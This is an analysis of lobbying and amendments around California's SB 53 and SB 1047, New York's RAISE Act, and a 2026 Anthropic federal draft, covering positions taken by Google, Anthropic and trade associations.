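Wiener made his last major changes to SB 53 on 5 September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then listed all the changes that had narrowed the bill since July, including some made before 5 September. One of those earlier changes was to the audit clause, which the committee itself had added in July. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that legislators removed the clause in late August, about six weeks later. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers at about the same time.

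| Subject | July 2025 | Text of 5 September 2025 | What the Chamber's coalition asked for in July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million, after the committee's amendments | $1 million | 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and board members | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | No contractors in the definition of "employee" |
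| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Developer publishes them | Developer sends confidential summaries to the state | Less detailed disclosure in general |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Narrower definitions of incidents |
| Third-party audits | Every year from 2030 | None | Nothing (the committee added the clause after the letter) |
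| False statements about risk | Illegal | Legal if made reasonably and in good faith | Illegal only if intentional or reckless |
| Changing whom the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology | No unchecked power for the attorney general |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $100 million, after the committee's amendments | $500 million | A test based on the model's risk instead |
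| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 | A narrower definition of catastrophic risk |

The September text also barred cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The ban covered any rule adopted since the start of 2025, so developers would not have to deal with differing local laws within California on top of any differences between state laws.

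Most of these changes made the law easier on developers, but the coalition didn't get everything it wanted. The threshold still depended on the developer's size, and the law included no grace period for correcting mistakes. Halving the number of casualties needed for a risk to count as catastrophic made the law stricter.

The reduced penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, and a far smaller share of Alphabet's. SB 1047's penalty depended on the cost of the model and could have reached tens of millions of dollars. The coalition's September letter still called $1 million excessive for what might be a "paperwork error".

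Narrowing the list of reportable incidents may matter more. The July text required developers to tell the state whenever someone stole a model's weights. The final text of SB 53 wouldn't require Google to report the theft of its best Gemini model's weights unless someone died or was injured as a result, and by then it might be too late to do much about it.

The public also learns less about the period before release if assessments of internal use are kept confidential. Companies often use a new model themselves before they sell it, and the committee's staff noted that the most serious risks may appear well before deployment. Large developers must send the state a summary of these assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. California's public records law doesn't apply to the summaries, so journalists and researchers can't request them.

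The whistleblower clauses changed late, between 2 and 5 September, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. The coalition had objected to calling contractors employees, but had suggested that a separate term could cover both groups. Instead, contractors lost all protection under the bill. Some contractors do important safety work, such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

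SB 53 seems to protect some people who speak up before harm has happened, although the Public Press reported that it doesn't. According to the committee's summary, covered employees may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and a danger exists before anyone is hurt. They may also report violations of the law itself. But the Public Press was right that the protection covers few people and that the danger has to be enormous. An engineer who doesn't work on safety, or who worries about something that might kill ten people, would have to rely on older, more general laws.

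The Chamber's coalition was still registered as "oppose unless amended" at the hearing on 11 September. That position was current, because the coalition's letter discussed the 5 September text and asked for more changes. It now wanted a clear statement that developers weren't responsible for models that others had substantially modified. Three more groups, including the Consumer Technology Association, had registered outright opposition since July. Two weeks after Newsom signed the bill, CCIA (2025) said it was still concerned about how SB 53 and other new tech laws would together affect innovation.

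### What Google did on SB 53

Google isn't on the committee's July or September lists of supporters and opponents, and it doesn't seem to have commented publicly on SB 53 before or after the signing. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it was signed. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that Meta called the new law "a positive step".

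The best evidence on Google's lobbying in 2025 comes from The Markup and its parent CalMatters, which compared Google's filings with its public positions. Google had registered to lobby on 17 California bills that year and had publicly stated its position on only one, about online age verification. So Google had no public position on SB 53 by mid-September, when the article appeared. The article names bills on social media warning labels and on algorithms that make health care decisions among the 17, but doesn't say whether SB 53 was one of them. If it was, Google lobbied on SB 53 without publicly stating its position.

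By that point, Google had disclosed spending nearly $700,000 on lobbying California officials in 2025. In 2024, the year of SB 1047, it had spent more than in the previous 20 years combined, partly to fight AI regulation and partly to lobby on payments for local news and on browser privacy.

Several people have described private lobbying on SB 53, but none named Google. Transformer heard that companies and their allies were complaining about paperwork, trade secrets and the patchwork of state laws, mostly in Wiener's office. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the damage whistleblowers could do by revealing proprietary information. Wiener's staff acknowledged that he had talked with TechNet before the vote. When the Public Press asked for records, the Senate Rules Committee released letters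 to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his office, citing a legal exemption. Those direct communications are the records most likely to show whether Google asked Wiener for changes.

Google might have stayed quiet because SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and Google DeepMind already had one. In its letter of support, Anthropic named Google DeepMind among the companies that had adopted similar practices. But Google could have accepted that requirement and still disliked the bill's penalties or reporting rules. Because Google stayed quiet, the associations it was paying could also oppose the bill without contradicting Google.

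Google's views on frontier regulation became a little clearer after SB 53 took effect. In July 2026 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, discussed a company proposal on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Google wants a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, an industry-based body supervised by a federal agency and modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Under the proposal, existing laws would apply to less capable AI systems in wide use.

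The proposal accepts that frontier models need their own rules, which is quite different from what the associations argued in 2024. It also differs considerably from SB 53, because it would leave much of the work to the industry and give the federal government the final say. But Google made the proposal ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, so it isn't good evidence of what Google wanted in Sacramento in 2025.

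### The browser bill

Google can do a lot to oppose a bill without taking a public position, as it did in 2025 with another California bill, Assembly Bill 566. The bill required web browsers to offer a setting that automatically tells websites not to share or sell the user's personal data. Google makes Chrome, the most widely used browser, and earns much of its money from advertising that relies on such data.

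In April 2025 Google emailed small business owners on one of its mailing lists, asking them to sign a petition against the bill. It told them the bill would make it harder to reach customers with online ads. Google's name wasn't on the petition, which officially came from the Connected Commerce Council. Navah Hopkins, a recipient who lived in Rhode Island, called the message "intentionally misleading". The bill's author, Assembly Member Josh Lowenthal, learned about the emails only when a reporter from The Markup and CalMatters asked him about them.

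The California Chamber of Commerce led the public opposition. Ronak Daylami, who had also testified against SB 1047, told legislators that browsers already competed to offer good privacy controls. TechNet also registered opposition. Google reported no payments to the Connected Commerce Council for lobbying in California, so the state's filings did not show that part of the campaign.

It's hard to tell how well this worked. Google had emailed small businesses about a similar bill in 2024. Newsom vetoed that bill but gave a different reason, saying that developers, rather than regulators, should first address design questions on mobile devices. In 2025 Lowenthal's office said it had received no signatures or messages from small business owners. Lowenthal did delay the new bill's effective date to 2027 and add liability protection for browser companies, crediting "colleagues and stakeholders"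 without naming them. Newsom signed the bill in October 2025.

Google opposed AB 566 through other groups while saying nothing itself, and some of those groups also lobbied on SB 53. But Google had a much stronger motive to oppose AB 566, which directly threatened its advertising business, so the case shows only that a similar campaign against SB 53 was possible.

### The chatbot bills

Google was far more open about a group of chatbot bills in 2026. Six states (Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska) considered bills that closely resembled a new Oregon law. The bills generally required chatbots to remind users that they aren't human, to avoid encouraging suicidal thoughts and to follow extra rules for children. Transformer reported that Google had voiced support for the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona.

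These bills differed from Oregon's law in ways that could help companies. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, an exemption that might cover some of Google's and Meta's chatbots. The bills limited who could sue, and the strictest of these limits left enforcement entirely to the state's attorney general. They also tended to apply the rules for children only when a company knew, or was reasonably certain, that a user was a minor. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who was campaigning for a different bill in Hawaii, said the bills would cement the status quo.

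It is less certain how much of the text came from Google. The similar wording suggests that somebody coordinated the bills. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, described a familiar practice in which lobbyists give legislators complete bills and amendments. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress said he hadn't seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" as it worked with lawmakers on individual provisions. Google didn't answer Transformer's questions about its role.

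The Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* and the later *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3078* show that Google testified in favour of SB 3001 at two stages in the state Senate. On 18 March 2026, a Google representative suggested changes to the text at a House hearing. Parts of the bill match what Google wants from Congress. Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* calls for a federal law requiring chatbots to state that they aren't sentient and to direct users to help when they ask about self-harm.

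The Chamber of Progress criticised the same Hawaii bill, but Google, a member, did not share its position. Bagchi said companies could not verify that a user was a minor without invading people's privacy. NetChoice objected to the bill's limits on targeted advertising, which it said would cost smaller companies revenue and leave the market to the largest ones. Governor Josh Green signed the bill on 14 July 2026 (Green, 2026, *Gov. Msg. No. 1350*).

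## Google and Tech:NYC on the RAISE Act

Google doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the RAISE Act, whether by letter, testimony or press statement, between the bill's introduction in March 2025 and Hochul's signature on 19 December. It may have written to state officials privately. San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators about the bill, of which 73 supported it, but didn't say who wrote the other six.

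### Alphabet's lobbying filings

The best evidence that Google lobbied on the bill is Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). It reported on 3 December, about two weeks before the signing, that Alphabet and Meta had "concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act". A companion article, *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025), found from the state lobbying commission's data that a handful of big technology companies had spent more on AI policy since 2023.

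The phrase "bills like the RAISE Act" is loose and doesn't show what Alphabet wanted. New York's filings also wouldn't list a separate sum for the RAISE Act.

City & State's *NY lobbyists raked in a record $384.8 million last year* (2026) lists the ten clients that spent the most on lobbying New York's state and city governments in 2025. Neither Google nor Alphabet is among them, and the tenth, a property developer, spent $1.8 million. So unless Alphabet split its spending between several client names, it spent no more than about $1.8 million on lobbying in New York that year, less than half a percent of the $384.8 million total. This estimate excludes whatever Google gave to trade associations. Two companies seeking casino licences each spent over $3 million. The technology interests on the list, Instacart and a group backed by Airbnb, were mostly concerned with delivery apps and short-term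 rentals.

Google had lobbied in Albany before. In 2024 the New York Post's *Meta, Google leading nearly $1M lobbying fight* described the two companies as leading a push to kill two bills on children's online safety. The article counted $823,235 in lobbying spending by a group of companies and advocacy organisations up to mid-March. But that figure covered all their lobbying in New York, and the filings didn't show their position on either bill.

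In October 2025 Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, said he had given the top AI companies affected by it an early draft about a year before and a second in December 2024, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Google probably received both, since it was plainly one of those companies. Bores said some groups had offered "very substantive engagement", but didn't name them. He complained that others had ignored the drafts and then spent heavily to kill the bill, and singled out Californian venture capital groups.

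Gounardes also blamed venture capitalists when San Francisco Public Press asked him about the negotiations with Hochul. Both sponsors publicly criticised their opponents, but neither singled out Google, which is weak evidence that the company wasn't leading the campaign. Google could still have lobbied privately or left the lobbying to an association.

### Google's place in Tech:NYC

Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology industry, was the association most involved. WRVO's *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI* (2025) reported that its members include Google and Meta. Tech:NYC is also on Google's 2025 list of the politically active groups to which its American policy team gives the most money, *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, which does not include amounts.

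The same list includes NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, which all asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. It also includes the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, so being on the list doesn't mean that Google agrees with everything a group says.

Google has a closer tie to Tech:NYC through its board, which includes William Floyd, Google's head of state and local government affairs in the United States, according to the list Tech:NYC publishes. Meta's representative, by comparison, is its head of product. Floyd, who is responsible for Google's lobbying of state governments, therefore had a seat on the board while Tech:NYC was lobbying on the RAISE Act.

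Tech:NYC's position isn't necessarily Google's. The board has about 70 members, including executives from Etsy, Goldman Sachs and Uber, and Floyd isn't on its executive committee. Most of the companies represented will never train a frontier model. Still, it's hard to imagine Tech:NYC campaigning for a frontier AI policy that Google strongly opposed.

### The case for a veto

Tech:NYC opposed the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025. Julie Samuels, then its president, told WRVO that the group didn't oppose state regulation but preferred a national standard. She objected to the bill's design because she wanted rules for specific uses of AI, such as health care decisions, whereas the RAISE Act put duties on the developers of large models regardless of how people used them.

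Two days later Samuels said in a Tech:NYC (2025) statement that several newly passed bills, including the RAISE Act, would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI". She predicted heavy compliance costs, especially for start-ups and smaller companies, and said the bills would prevent industries such as finance, advertising and medicine from adopting the latest AI. Tech:NYC also strongly urged Hochul to use her veto, according to the National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025).

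Most of this applies poorly to the RAISE Act. The bill's $100 million threshold excluded nearly every start-up. The National Law Review noted that the bill didn't make companies liable for simply adding a layer on top of someone else's frontier model. A hospital using Gemini would have had no duties under the bill, which could have hurt it only indirectly, if Google had responded by raising its prices or withholding a model from New York.

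Samuels was talking about several bills at once, which may explain the mismatch. Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Pressed by Industry to Block Tech Safety Bills* (2025) reported that the industry also wanted a veto of a bill restricting the use of health data, which could have affected medicine and advertising far more directly.

Two of the other associations that Google funds appealed to Hochul on 17 June. CCIA (2025) said the bill would punish developers for uses of their models that they couldn't predict or control, which would especially harm openly published models. Writing for NetChoice, Hedger (2025) made the same complaint about misuse in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* and said that terms such as "unreasonable risk" were too vague to follow. The associations had made both arguments against SB 1047.

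Hedger also argued that the bill might violate the First Amendment. It required developers to describe how they would reduce the risk of critical harm, which he said would force them to express opinions about the dangers of their own products. He relied on a 2024 decision in which a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument from NetChoice about a California law on websites. If Hedger was right, SB 53 would be vulnerable too, since it also requires developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks.

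His claim that the bill would put companies based in New York at a disadvantage was weaker. According to WRVO, the bill applied to frontier models developed, deployed or set to operate in the state. A Californian company with customers in New York would have had the same duties as a local one. The Chamber of Progress nevertheless called the bill "an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups.

### The sponsors' answer on business

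Gounardes and Bores (2025) replied in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that the industry was already accepting similar rules elsewhere. In August, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI. They said this showed it "was always a lie" to call such safeguards bad for business or impossible to follow.

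The European code is good evidence that developers could comply with the RAISE Act. It's weaker evidence about cost, because a company may sign a code to keep a large market even if complying is expensive. It also doesn't show that a separate New York law would add no cost, but, as with SB 1047, much of the work done for Europe would have carried over.

The sponsors made a similar argument when Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. In *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible. Now, New York Must Act*, Gounardes and Bores (2025) called the law "pro-safety and pro-innovation" and said AI had to be trustworthy to reach its potential.

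Bores also gave Transformer an economic argument for having a law. He said a company facing quarterly profit targets, or trying to raise money, has a strong incentive to take shortcuts on safety. He thought government should set a minimum standard so that every developer knew what it had to meet. On this view, the law protects careful companies from competitors that save time and money by testing less. Google already had a safety framework, so it might have benefited if the law required roughly what that framework contained.

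In December, Gounardes said the bill was "like putting seatbelts in a Lamborghini", which suggests that safety costs little compared with the product. That is fair for publishing a safety plan, but less obviously so for the bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, which could have kept a product off the market altogether.

Some of the businesses Tech:NYC was worried about disagreed with it. San Francisco Public Press found start-ups and venture capital firms among the bill's supporters. Their letters don't measure opinion across the sector, but they show that the sector was divided. None of these statements from either side included an estimate of the jobs or investment New York could lose.

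### Tech:NYC turns to California's law

By December Tech:NYC was asking instead for rules similar to California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* reported that members of the industry were lobbying for New York to adopt SB 53's framework in place of the RAISE Act. Samuels said that "in the absence of congressional action" Hochul and the sponsors could align the state's rules with those California was already putting into effect. If the two states had similar frameworks, she said, "we've just created a national standard, which is what the country needs."

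In June she had wanted rules for particular uses of AI. SB 53, like the RAISE Act, regulates the developers of large models regardless of how the models are used, so Tech:NYC had in effect given up its main objection in principle. She also described California's framework as "more or less agreed to", which overstated the agreement, since several associations that Google funds had opposed SB 53 until its last committee hearing. But once Newsom had signed it, SB 53 would bind the largest developers whatever New York did, so arguing against that kind of law in New York could achieve little.

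On the day Newsom signed SB 53, the sponsors had also said that California and New York could together create a "de facto" national standard. They regarded California's law as a minimum that New York should build on, while Samuels wanted the two states to have much the same rules.

Tech:NYC also had access to Hochul. The American Prospect reported that the association and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for her. Supporters of the RAISE Act held fundraisers for her too, and one that Bores co-hosted in October raised nearly $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations had no effect on her decisions. These reports do not connect Google to the fundraisers.

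### Why Google might prefer a matching law

Google hasn't said whether it wanted New York to copy SB 53. If it did, the most likely reason is that a copy would have given it very little new work. If New York's law had the same requirements as SB 53 in the same words, Google could use one framework and one set of internal procedures for both states. The main change would be that New York's attorney general could also punish violations, as Lapowsky pointed out in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*.

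If New York's law had differed from California's SB 53, Google's lawyers would have had to compare two definitions of a reportable incident and either write a second safety document or make one satisfy both states. The different reporting deadlines would have been easy to handle, because a company could report everything within New York's 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. New York's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models would have been harder to handle because SB 53 had no equivalent, so a model that was legal to release in California could have been illegal to release in New York.

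The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank also on Google's funding list, later wrote that the two laws ended up so similar that developers weren't yet facing the large extra burden supporters of federal preemption had expected.

But a company that only wanted weaker rules would also have asked New York to copy SB 53, because the RAISE Act was stricter on most points. Samuels' public statements don't show whether the aim was uniform rules, lighter rules or both.

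Google's lobbying in Washington suggests that its first choice was to have no state rules of this kind, and two matching laws would have been a reasonable second choice. Earlier in 2025 Google and OpenAI pushed for a federal provision that would have effectively barred states from regulating AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. They argued that a hodgepodge of state laws would create legal uncertainty and stifle innovation. The Senate dropped the provision in July.

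A veto would have left Google with one state law to follow instead of two, but the sponsors could have tried again with a strict bill. Route Fifty reported that adopting California's law would in effect create a national standard and make stronger measures harder to pass. That may have benefited a large developer more than a veto.

### What Tech:NYC reportedly asked for

Hochul went further than Tech:NYC had asked, according to Lapowsky's unnamed sources. Two people who had reviewed the governor's changes said she proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with SB 53's, with minimal changes. The sources also said Tech:NYC had told lawmakers during negotiations that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. Hochul's proposal didn't reflect those preferences. Tech:NYC declined to comment, and Lapowsky doesn't specify which wording it preferred.

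This is compatible with what Tech:NYC said in public. Samuels had called for a "similar" framework, which could have kept some of New York's language. But the sources quoted in the article disliked the rewrite and had a reason to make Hochul look more extreme than the industry's own lobbyists. They were also describing what Tech:NYC told lawmakers, and Tech:NYC may have told the governor's office something else.

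The account doesn't reveal what Google wanted either. Some Tech:NYC members could have liked parts of the RAISE Act while others wanted an exact copy of SB 53. If the sources were right, though, Tech:NYC was willing to keep some provisions that differed from SB 53 because it thought they were better drafted, so identical rules in both states were not its only concern.

Legislative leaders refused to simply copy California's law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that they negotiated back a handful of measures that went beyond it, and Hochul signed the bill on that basis. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result the same day. Samuels called aligning the act "largely" with California's law "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" and thanked Hochul for her leadership. She didn't complain about the restored measures.

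## Anthropic's conditional support

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, set out its position on SB 1047 in a seven-page letter that is public in full. In the letter, headed "support if amended" and dated 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it didn't support the bill as written but would if Wiener made every change it listed. If he made only some of them, it "may or may not" support the bill.

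### What Anthropic wanted to keep and remove

Anthropic wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", which would require developers that spent more than $100 million training a model to publish a safety framework and be honest about whether they followed it. A developer would share liability if a poor framework contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic said it had applied its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to two major product launches and found it a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train such a model. It also said some regulation was needed because companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks by themselves.

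Anthropic's main objection was to broad enforcement before any harm had occurred, because nobody knew yet which precautions the state should enforce. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A new agency with no experience of building frontier models might easily require the wrong precautions.

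Anthropic therefore asked Wiener to drop the planned Frontier Model Division and let the state act before any harm only if a developer failed to write, publish or carry out a framework, if it made materially false statements about the framework, or if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. Otherwise the bill would rely on the threat of liability. Developers could put what they liked in their frameworks, but after a catastrophe a court would consider a framework's quality when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

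This put Anthropic at odds with the trade associations, which wanted liability to fall on whoever misused a model. Anthropic agreed that a court shouldn't blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on a laptop, because the manufacturer can't realistically prevent it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. The argument works best for models that a developer runs itself, since other people can undo that training by fine-tuning a published model.

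Anthropic also wanted to delete clauses that it thought had little to do with catastrophes, including the uniform price schedule for computing power and the checks on cloud customers, which it said duplicated federal requirements. Anthropic had no cloud business, so these deletions would have helped Google more. It wanted whistleblower protections to cover only a developer's direct employees, and only when they reported false statements or failures to follow the framework. It complained that the clause on contractors seemed to cover everyone "from data labelers to food vendors". It also asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, arguing that the shorter deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident.

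### What the August amendments changed

Wiener's amendments of 15 August met many of these requests. He said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry (Zeff, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, 2024). But he said the changes didn't give every stakeholder everything it had requested (Campus Technology, *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*, 2024).

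Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, described the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares what Anthropic had asked for with his account and the company's later comments.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | Result in August 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Drop the Frontier Model Division | Dropped, but the existing Government Operations Agency took over its three most important tasks |
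| Before harm, penalties only for a missing framework, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Civil penalties only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk |
| Make the framework's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Added |
| Publish frameworks, with redactions | Added |
| Remove the penalty of perjury | Removed |
| Remove uniform pricing | Removed |
| Don't require detailed test plans before training | Developers record specific tests before release instead |
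| Treat a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Threshold set at $10 million |
| Remove deletion of a model's weights as a remedy | The bill no longer names deletion or full shutdown as remedies |
| Remove checks on cloud customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours kept |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower clauses | Contractors kept, with simpler duties for their employers |

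The amended bill's penalties were in one way more lenient than those Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic wanted the state to be able to penalise a developer that published no framework or lied about following it, even if no one was at risk. According to Calvin, the amended bill allowed civil penalties against developers only if a violation caused harm or an imminent risk. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to comply.

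Zeff wrote that the amendments gave California's government less power over AI companies. That is clearly true of penalties, but some of the other changes made the bill stricter. The rules for auditors became binding, whereas the Frontier Model Division would only have issued guidance. Wiener also narrowed the bill's exclusion for harms that relied on publicly accessible information, so that it covered only information an ordinary person could reasonably find. The exclusion would no longer cover a bioweapon recipe that a model assembled from obscure virology papers.

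Anthropic had defended its proposals in July by arguing that premature standards might not reduce risk at all and that a narrower bill could attract wider support. Little of that support appeared. The California Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice still asked for a veto, and there is no sign that Google dropped its opposition. Anthropic itself moved closer to supporting the bill but did not fully support it.

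### The letter to Newsom

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) sent Newsom its assessment in a letter signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Anthropic now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but it said it wasn't certain, and it didn't ask Newsom to sign the bill.

Amodei thought the bill's greatest benefit was that it would require companies to have safety frameworks and be honest about them. Some companies still had no framework, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its test results. Linking liability to a framework's quality would also give companies a reason to invest in safety research. He expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in perhaps one to three years and doubted that Congress would act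 in time.

Amodei's main worry was that the audits could bring back prescriptive standards. The Government Operations Agency would write binding rules for auditors, who would check developers' compliance with the entire bill, including its broad duty to take reasonable care. Anthropic's July letter hadn't mentioned audits. Amodei also called the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm "a vector for overreach", though he thought the burdens would probably be manageable if the state used its powers sensibly.

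Amodei also wrote in the letter that any future law should ensure transparency about safety practices, create incentives to make those practices effective and cause as little collateral damage as possible. He warned that with transparency alone, a company could announce very weak precautions and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He added that more detailed rules might make sense once the industry had worked out its best practices, perhaps in as little as two to three years.

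### Endorsing SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after Wiener's last major amendments. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It said that competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that a law would stop any of them from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. It would have preferred a federal law, but expected AI to keep advancing before one was passed.

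SB 53 resembled what Anthropic had wanted in 2024. Developers could decide what went into their frameworks and had 15 days to report most incidents. The bill created no new regulator, didn't require checks on cloud customers, and didn't include contractors among the whistleblowers it protected. It also excluded harm from lawful federal government activity, which is close to the exemption Anthropic had requested for military and intelligence operations.

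SB 53's main omission was the rule Anthropic had called the core of its 2024 proposal, which would have made a developer's liability for a catastrophe depend on the quality of its framework. The law's fines give a developer a reason to follow its own framework, but not to write a demanding one. This is close to the weakness Amodei had warned Newsom about. Anthropic endorsed the bill anyway, perhaps because the veto had shown how hard it was to pass anything stronger.

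The company still wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules. It also warned that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models. In 2024 it had asked for less precise testing requirements and for an agency that could raise the threshold to cover fewer models. The shift is consistent with its argument that rules should become stricter as the field matures.

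San Francisco Public Press, citing California's lobbying records, reported that Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on SB 53. That figure may include work on other bills, and it doesn't show what Anthropic asked for. Google had reported nearly $700,000 of lobbying on all California matters by mid-September that year. SB 53 lost its whistleblower protection for contractors only days before Anthropic endorsed the bill. Anthropic had wanted contractors left out of SB 1047's protections, but no public document shows that it repeated that request for SB 53.

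On 19 December Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the same day.

### From concerns to support on the RAISE Act

Anthropic had been much less supportive of the RAISE Act when it passed the legislature in June 2025. TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reported that the company had no official position. Its co-founder Jack Clark, however, listed several concerns on X. He thought that some key definitions were too broad or unclear, and that 72 hours was too little time to report a safety incident. He also worried that the state could punish a developer before the developer could correct its safety plan. He wrote that multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations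 were "a real risk to smaller companies".

Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported these remarks alongside the industry's calls for a veto, although Clark doesn't seem to have asked for one. His point about smaller companies was weak because, as the bill's author replied, the RAISE Act's spending threshold excluded them, and courts usually keep maximum fines for severe violations. The author also compared the 72-hour deadline to the one financial firms already had for cyber incidents, and said a short initial report would be enough. Anthropic's objection to the deadline was at least consistent with its request for 15 days in California a year earlier.

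By the time Hochul signed the act, she and legislative leaders had agreed to replace most of it. The rewrite narrowed the incidents that developers had to report but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting them. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic then expressed support while continuing to call for a federal law, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. Sarah Heck, its head of external affairs, said the California and New York laws "should inspire Congress to build on them", as quoted in Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It isn't clear whether Anthropic had pressed Hochul for any of the changes.

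Anthropic also began spending heavily on elections. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First, a group backing congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). That is a hundred times the sum reported for SB 53. Public First's main opponent, the political committee Leading the Future, wanted lighter regulation and was campaigning against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act.

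### The federal draft of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar (2026). It also called for compulsory independent safety tests of the most powerful models. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

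The draft would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, but not state laws on subjects such as child safety and civil rights. In place of the three overridden laws, independent evaluators would check developers and their models. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

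The department could then ask a federal court to block the model, but only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

Safety advocates were angry. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress that July. Both would override much the same state laws. But Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power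 to set such standards later. Nat Purser of AVERI said that a law overriding state rules should at least be able to change with the technology.

Calvin, who had since become the top lawyer at Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said he was "viscerally angry" about the draft. He pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. The draft also restricted state legislatures and courts, so he thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it was under existing law. Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

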